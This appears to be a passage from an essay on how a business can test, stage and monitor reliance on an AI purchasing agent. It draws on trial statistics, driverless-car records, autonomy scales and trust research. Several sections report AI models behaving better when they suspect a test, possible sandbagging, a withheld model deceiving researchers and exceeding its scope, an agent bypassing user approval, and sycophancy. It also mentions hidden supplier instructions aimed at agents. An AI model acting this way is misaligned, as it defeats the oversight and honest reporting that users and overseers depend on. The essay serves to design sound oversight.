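The calculation for the agent's silence about its reasons works here too, in a more general form:

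odds of bias after the trial = odds before × (chance of this record if biased ÷ chance if unbiased)

Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the agent favours sponsored suppliers. If no trial order gave it an opportunity to do so, the results are equally likely whether or not it has that bias, so her estimate is still 1% after 373 orders or 373,000.

Now suppose that 50 of the orders did involve a sponsored supplier, and that a biased agent would have steered 20% of them to that supplier. The chance that such an agent would steer none of the 50 is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. If she sees no steering, her suspicion falls from 1% to about one in seven million. Even ten such orders without steering would lower it to about one in 900.

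A subtle bias is much harder to rule out. A biased agent that steers only 2% of those orders would have about a 36% chance of steering none of the 50, so her suspicion would fall only from 1% to about 0.4%.

So she should choose trial orders that test the suspicion. An order counts towards the 50 only if somebody else had a better offer and she could tell. When Northgate really is cheapest, choosing it doesn't show whether the agent is honest. The most useful orders are close calls, where a dishonest agent could favour Northgate and still have a plausible excuse.

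She may not know which suppliers pay the vendor, but she can swap the suppliers' names in the practice orders. In half the orders, Northgate offers the paper at £50 and a rival offers it at £46, and in the other half their prices are reversed. An agent that ignores the names will choose the £46 offer equally often in both halves. Repeating this with each of her approved suppliers would test for a preference, whether it came from a commission or from training.

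### Three assumptions behind the numbers

These calculations depend on the orders being independent, the system staying the same, and the agent behaving in the trial as it will afterwards.

The 373 orders count as separate tests only if they are independent. If the firm buys the same ten items over and over, and the agent always treats each item the same way, they amount to ten tests repeated many times. That is fine while the firm goes on buying those ten items, but ten clean tests leave the upper bound on the error rate for other items at about 26%. Mistakes can also share a cause, as when one wrong entry in the stock list spoils every order for a month. The owner can look for this by sorting the errors by item, supplier and week, and by including unusual orders in the trial. She also needs orders from bad weeks, when a supplier has run out or prices have jumped, because a record from quiet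 months won't show how the agent handles them.

The orders count fully as evidence only if the same version handled them all. If the vendor replaces the model after 200 orders, only the remaining 173 directly test the new one, and even if all of those were clean, the upper bound is 1.7% instead of 0.8%. The older orders are still some evidence if the change was small, which the owner can't easily tell. A new system prompt can matter as much as a new model, as xAI found with Grok. She can check whether the records list the same version for every order and ask the vendor to confirm that its instructions haven't changed.

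Anyone who relies on a trial assumes that the system will behave the same way in use, and people have long known that this assumption can fail. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. A dishonest vendor could likewise tell its agent to ignore Northgate's commission for a customer's first three months.

Language models can also recognise tests without being told to. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The models were less likely to misbehave covertly in those cases. Training against covert misbehaviour greatly reduced it but also made the models mention tests more often, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

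Developers have reported similar problems with their own models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it thought they were testing it, and OpenAI has warned that GPT-6 Astra could secretly do badly on tests. Most of this evidence comes from artificial scenarios about safety, which are easier to recognise as tests than a request for ten boxes of paper. Nobody seems to have shown that a purchasing agent behaves better during a trial than in normal use, but a clean trial can't rule this out.

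Even a small chance that a biased agent would behave well throughout the trial makes the evidence much weaker. If that chance were one in 1,000, the owner's suspicion after 50 orders without steering would be about one in 100,000, not one in seven million. If it were one in ten, her suspicion would be about one in 1,000, and further trial orders would hardly reduce it.

She can make the trial harder to recognise. The agent should place real orders with real money, under the same instructions it will have later, and nothing it reads should mention a trial. The name-swapping orders can't be entirely real, because she has to invent some of the offers, but they should look as much like ordinary orders as possible. The vendor shouldn't know which orders she will examine or when she plans to stop.

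### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars raised the same questions earlier, with much more at stake. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. The death rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went on sale.

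Companies began carrying passengers in driverless cars without waiting for proof. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports about 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to March 2026, from five urban areas. At the average rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about 2.4 deaths over that distance. At that rate, chance alone would produce no deaths about 9% of the time, so even a record with no deaths wouldn't yet meet the 95% standard.

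Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence about them builds up faster. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own researchers wrote it. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, Waymo's cars were involved in 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

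Over the longer distance, Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. Even allowing for luck, the true average for that many miles is unlikely to be above 8. If the comparison with human drivers is fair, the cars are much safer in this respect.

People outside the company have reached the same general conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, also studied the cars. Its report, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts their rate of crashes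 serious enough to report to the police at 68% below that of human drivers.

The average in that study also hides large differences between cities. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The owner should break down her own record by type of purchase, since an agent that buys paper perfectly and gets packaging wrong could still have a respectable average. The researchers calculated a rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

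Waymo's record has limits that would apply to the purchasing agent too. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to analysts, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence of how they would drive on a mountain pass in snow. Waymo has also changed its software over those miles, so the total is evidence about today's version only if the updates haven't made it worse. But the evidence comes from ordinary journeys with paying passengers, not from a separate trial in which the cars could behave better.

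A single Waymo car would have taken centuries to build this record, and the owner could also benefit from pooling. If 1,000 firms each placed ten orders a week through the same version of the agent, they would reach 37,400 orders in under four weeks. The pooled record would help her only if the firms checked their orders and someone other than the vendor counted the failures. It would also have to include firms that buy what she buys, from suppliers that might be paying for the agent's favour. If Northgate sells only in her county, the other 999 firms' orders would provide no evidence about it.

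## Extending reliance in steps and withdrawing it

The owner can reduce her checks on the purchasing agent gradually, before the evidence about it is complete. She can let it buy cheap things on its own while her staff still approve the expensive ones, and give it more freedom as it builds a good record.

### Starting where mistakes are cheap

It makes sense to start with cheap orders that the firm can undo. If the agent buys the wrong envelopes from a supplier that accepts returns, someone just has to send them back. Buying on 30 days' credit also gives the firm time to dispute an invoice, whereas it may never recover a bank transfer to the wrong account.

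The break-even calculation shows how much sooner she can release small orders than large ones. Suppose two of the firm's ten orders in a typical week cost less than £100, three cost between £100 and £500, and five cost more. As before, a check costs £2 and a wrong order costs the firm half its price on average.

| Orders released from checking | Average price | Average loss if wrong | Break-even error rate | Clean orders needed first |
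|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £100 | £80 | £40 | 5% | 59 |
| £100 to £500 | £300 | £150 | 1.3% | 224 |
| £500 to £1,000 | £750 | £375 | 0.5% | 561 |

The last column counts clean orders of every size, so it is valid only if the agent gets large orders wrong no more often than small ones. She should set these numbers before the trial starts, because after four good months 170 orders will look close enough to 224, especially to the person doing the checking.

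Evidence also builds up more slowly when staff stop checking some orders. If they checked all ten every week, they would reach 561 checks in 56 weeks. If they stop checking the small orders after 59 checks and the middle ones after 224, only five orders a week are left to check, and they won't reach 561 until about week 95.

Staff should still check a random sample of the released orders. Once the agent can place every order alone, checking one in five costs about £208 a year, compared with £1,040 for checking them all. But a sample is slow to reveal a change. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, staff would need 20 checks on average to find a mistake, which would take ten weeks. By then the agent would have got about five orders wrong, costing about £1,250.

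### What sends the agent back

The owner should therefore also decide in advance what takes freedom away:

- *A serious breach.* If the agent pays an account that isn't on file, splits an order to get round a limit or alters a record, she suspends its payments until the vendor explains what happened. One such order is enough.
- *Ordinary mistakes.* If staff find two wrong orders among the last 50 they checked, they go back to approving everything. An agent with an error rate of 0.8% would have about a 6% chance of failing this test through bad luck, while one whose rate had risen to 5% would have about a 72% chance of failing it.
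- *A new model or new instructions.* The agent goes back to the top of the table and needs 59 clean orders before it can buy anything without approval.
- *A change in sponsorship.* If the vendor starts taking commission from Northgate, staff approve every order for goods that Northgate sells until the agent has passed the name-swapping test again. Clean orders alone wouldn't be enough.

None of this works unless somebody can still do the buying. If the old buyer has left and nobody else has placed an order for a year, the owner may keep using an agent she no longer has reason to rely on, because she would otherwise run out of toner. She could avoid this by having a member of staff place a few orders by hand each month.

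### Levels of autonomy

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes how well an agent performs from how independently it works. For example, a very capable agent may still need permission before spending any money. Most published tests of autonomy, however, measure performance.

In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale that measures an agent's autonomy by what is left for the user to do. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who makes the decisions and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and the work. At level 3 she is a *consultant*, who gives advice and preferences on request while the agent leads. At level 4 she is an *approver*, who steps in only when the agent is stuck or is about to do something risky. At level 5 she is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs but not redirect the agent.

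*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied a scale of this kind to 30 products. It placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 to 5. Once a user had sent a request, five of the products offered no easy way to intervene until the agent finished.

The scale is useful for comparing products, but it is too coarse to be the owner's plan, because someone who approves £40 orders and someone who approves £900 orders both rank as approvers.

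A product may also fail to enforce the level it appears to offer. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), researchers set the level for supply-chain agents in the system prompt, for instance by telling an agent not to carry out its suggestions without the user's approval. An agent can fail to follow such an instruction. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes let an AI reviewer approve an action without telling the user. The action in the example was only creating a draft email. Still, the owner should place a test order to see whether the agent stops, and keep the limits at the bank, where the agent can't change them.

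### How users widen an agent's freedom

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of what people actually do. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and other agents built on its models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

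The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models' abilities.

Anthropic also analysed nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and this share was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible.

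These figures have several weaknesses. Claude did most of the classifying and tended to record human involvement where there was none. The users with 750 sessions had all signed up within the previous few months, so they were unusually keen, and people who had a bad experience may have left before they got that far. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they were attempting harder tasks. And programmers can run code to see whether it works, so their agents are easier to supervise than most. Anthropic acknowledges most of this. It also argues that models can handle more freedom than people give them, a conclusion in which it has a financial interest because it charges for their use.

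Anthropic had found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, at least on complex tasks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In those sessions it stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, and users corrected it or complained after about 46% of their requests. The two groups of users differ, so neither result disproves the other, but the owner shouldn't count on an agent to ask whenever it should.

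Baumann and colleagues also found that code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, nearly four times the rate for code written by people. Users kept more of the agent's code in those sessions than when they and the agent both wrote code, perhaps because the code was better or because they checked it less carefully.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed programmers and found that the autonomy they reported giving agents varied much more between people than between kinds of work. If two managers at the firm would give the same agent very different limits, at least one of them is probably relying on temperament rather than evidence.

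### Matching trust to capability

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, gives the standard account of what such managers should aim for. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's real capabilities *calibration*. People who trust a system too much will misuse it, for instance by letting it work unchecked on a job it can't do, while people who trust it too little will leave it idle and do the work by hand.

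They described two further qualities of well-placed trust. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An owner who trusted the agent equally at error rates of 5% and 0.5% would have poor resolution, although her trust might happen to be right at one of those rates. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or moment in time. An owner with high specificity might rely on the agent for paper but not packaging, and rely on it less in the week after an update.

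Calibration is hard to maintain because people check less carefully when they rarely find faults. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. People whose system was consistently reliable caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People did much better when monitoring the engines was their only task, but the firm's staff will always have other work. A later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that experts had the same problem and that simple practice didn't fix it.

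People can miss things simply because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People checking an agent that gets one order in 100 wrong have the same kind of task. If they miss 30% of its mistakes, then the upper bound on its error rate after 373 orders in which they found no mistakes is about 1.1%, not 0.8%.

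*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rightly concludes that if people approve whatever an agent proposes, the agent is working more independently than the company's policy states. A company should therefore record how long each approval takes and how often staff change or reject a proposal. It should also insert some wrong proposals, blocked from going through, and see whether anyone notices. If staff approve a four-way price comparison in two seconds, the approval time is enough to show that they aren't checking it.

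### How gradual trust goes wrong

Even when people extend reliance in careful steps, they can extend it further than the evidence supports. Larger orders call for a longer record, but people usually raise a limit because the last one caused no trouble. If an agent has bought £80 worth of envelopes without error for a year, that shows little about how it would handle £8,000, and a dishonest vendor would have good reason not to cheat on the small orders.

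Commercial pressure also favors removing approvals quickly. A vendor that charges per order earns more when nobody has to approve anything, and it could offer a discount to customers who turn approvals off. The owner has reasons to hurry too, since she bought the agent to save staff time and her competitors may already be doing so.

A third danger comes from using many copies of one model. When a human buyer makes a mistake, buyers at other firms are unaffected. But if 1,000 firms use the same version of the agent, a faulty update could make all of them order the wrong toner on the same morning. Pooling their records beforehand would have given the firms good evidence about the old version, but would not have protected them from errors in the update.

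A second copy of the agent also makes a poor checker. Suppose the agent gets one order in 100 wrong. If the checker fails independently and misses one in ten of those mistakes, one order in 1,000 goes through wrong. If it shares the agent's blind spots, it may miss nearly every mistake, and the figure stays close to one in 100. Using a different model as the checker only partly solves this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

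### Two models that OpenAI held back

In 2026, OpenAI withdrew one model from its own staff and withheld another from its customers. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the first case. A few people inside the company had been using a model trained to work on tasks for long periods, and OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI then wrote new tests based on those failures, gave users more control, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

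That last change matters for purchasing too, because someone checking each payment separately wouldn't notice that the agent had split a large order to stay under the limit.

This is roughly what the owner's plan requires: a small start, a pause, new tests based on what went wrong, and a cautious return. It also shows why she needs to withdraw permissions when the system fails in ways she didn't foresee. OpenAI could do this easily because only its own staff were using the model. It would have been harder with thousands of paying customers.

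In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Both accounts describe faults that would disqualify a purchasing agent, even if it were good at finding cheap paper.

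OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the new model's cybersecurity risk as "critical", and that it is the company's first public model to be rated "high" for speeding up AI development. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters as a result.

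The delay lasted less than two months. The release came days before Anthropic was due to go public, though that timing doesn't show that OpenAI hurried. The news reports mostly give the model's scores on professional and scientific work, not how often it now exceeds its authority. A vendor planning to switch to GPT-6.2 should ask OpenAI for that figure, and the owner should treat GPT-6.2 as a new model.

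### Treating the model as possibly compromised

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella thinks companies should assume that an AI model may already be working against them. In an essay posted on X on 10 October 2026, he compared models to *insider threats*, the security term for people who can do harm because they already have access. Financial Express quotes him as saying that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, not that models are necessarily malicious.

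Nadella's main proposal is to separate intelligence from authority. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that may recommend a transaction but can't approve it or carry it out. According to NDTV Profit (2026), he also thinks that no model should check its own work or be able to extend its own permissions, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least".

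Microsoft sells AI models and infrastructure, so it would gain if companies took this advice. In an earlier essay, from June, Nadella urged businesses to make it easy to switch between models. Javaid Sofi agreed, but observed that this would steer spending towards Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which profits whichever model customers choose. Microsoft could also earn money by hosting the controls that sit outside the model. Its commercial interest is a reason to compare prices, but it doesn't justify giving an agent unlimited access to a company's bank account.

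Nadella wants a person to be able to stop the model, and wants companies to keep testing their systems. Testing would be pointless if no result could change how companies used them. Dempsey's article in The Journal therefore overstates Nadella's disagreement with the European politicians who talk of making AI trustworthy. It takes him to be arguing that AI can never be trusted and that human oversight is impossible.

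The opposing view is that an AI system can earn trust. Anthropic describes the rise in sessions where people don't approve each action as a "steady accumulation of trust", and argues that requiring approval for every action would cause delay without necessarily making anyone safer. That argument has some force, because people tend to check less carefully when things rarely go wrong.

Each view suits a different part of the owner's plan. A long record is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, so it can justify fewer checks. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because a supplier could hide instructions for AI agents on its website tomorrow, and 2,000 earlier clean orders wouldn't show how the agent would respond. The spending limits should therefore depend on how much the firm can afford to lose, however good the record is. Nadella's emergency brake is similarly limited, since stopping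 the agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already made.

### Whether monitored reliance is trust

Someone might object that a person who caps, samples and tests a system all year doesn't trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports this objection, suggesting that beyond some threshold, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less she trusts him. Trying to reason away the risk of trusting someone may also turn trust into mere reliance.

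For the purchasing agent, the owner can accept the objection. She had already decided that "reliance" was the better word, and her plan requires nothing more. She does lose some of the benefit of trust, because people who trust each other needn't spend effort checking up on each other. But if she checks one order in five, she still saves four-fifths of that effort.

The objection matters more for her relationship with the vendor. Baier's test of whether a relationship of trust is sound is whether it would survive each side knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. An honest vendor loses nothing by learning that the owner samples orders. If the vendor has been relying on her never to check, the relationship fails the test, and she would be better off without it.

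### Trusting people to make them trustworthy

People sometimes deliberately trust someone before they have evidence that the person is trustworthy. Parents may lend a teenager the car while half expecting her to misuse it, because they hope that being trusted will make her more responsible. Philosophers call this *therapeutic trust*. Victoria McGeer argues that it can be rational because the parents' hope may move the teenager to live up to it. Pamela Hieronymi doubts that it is full trust, since the parents don't yet believe that their daughter is trustworthy, and the daughter could fairly complain about that. Even on Hieronymi's view, though, lending her the car might make her more responsible.

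The firm's old buyer might also have taken more care to deserve a company card if the owner had given him one a little early.

There is no good reason to expect this from the purchasing agent, because raising its limit from £100 to £500 changes nothing inside the model. If she added "we trust you" to its instructions, it might write or even act differently, but she would have to test that like any other change of wording. If the developer trained later versions on customers' approvals, they could become sycophantic, as GPT-4o did.

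She would do better to use therapeutic trust with the colleague who checks the agent's orders. He may well check more carefully if she tells him that she is counting on him. She should also tell him that some of the orders contain planted mistakes, because if he found out on his own, he might conclude that she had never trusted him.
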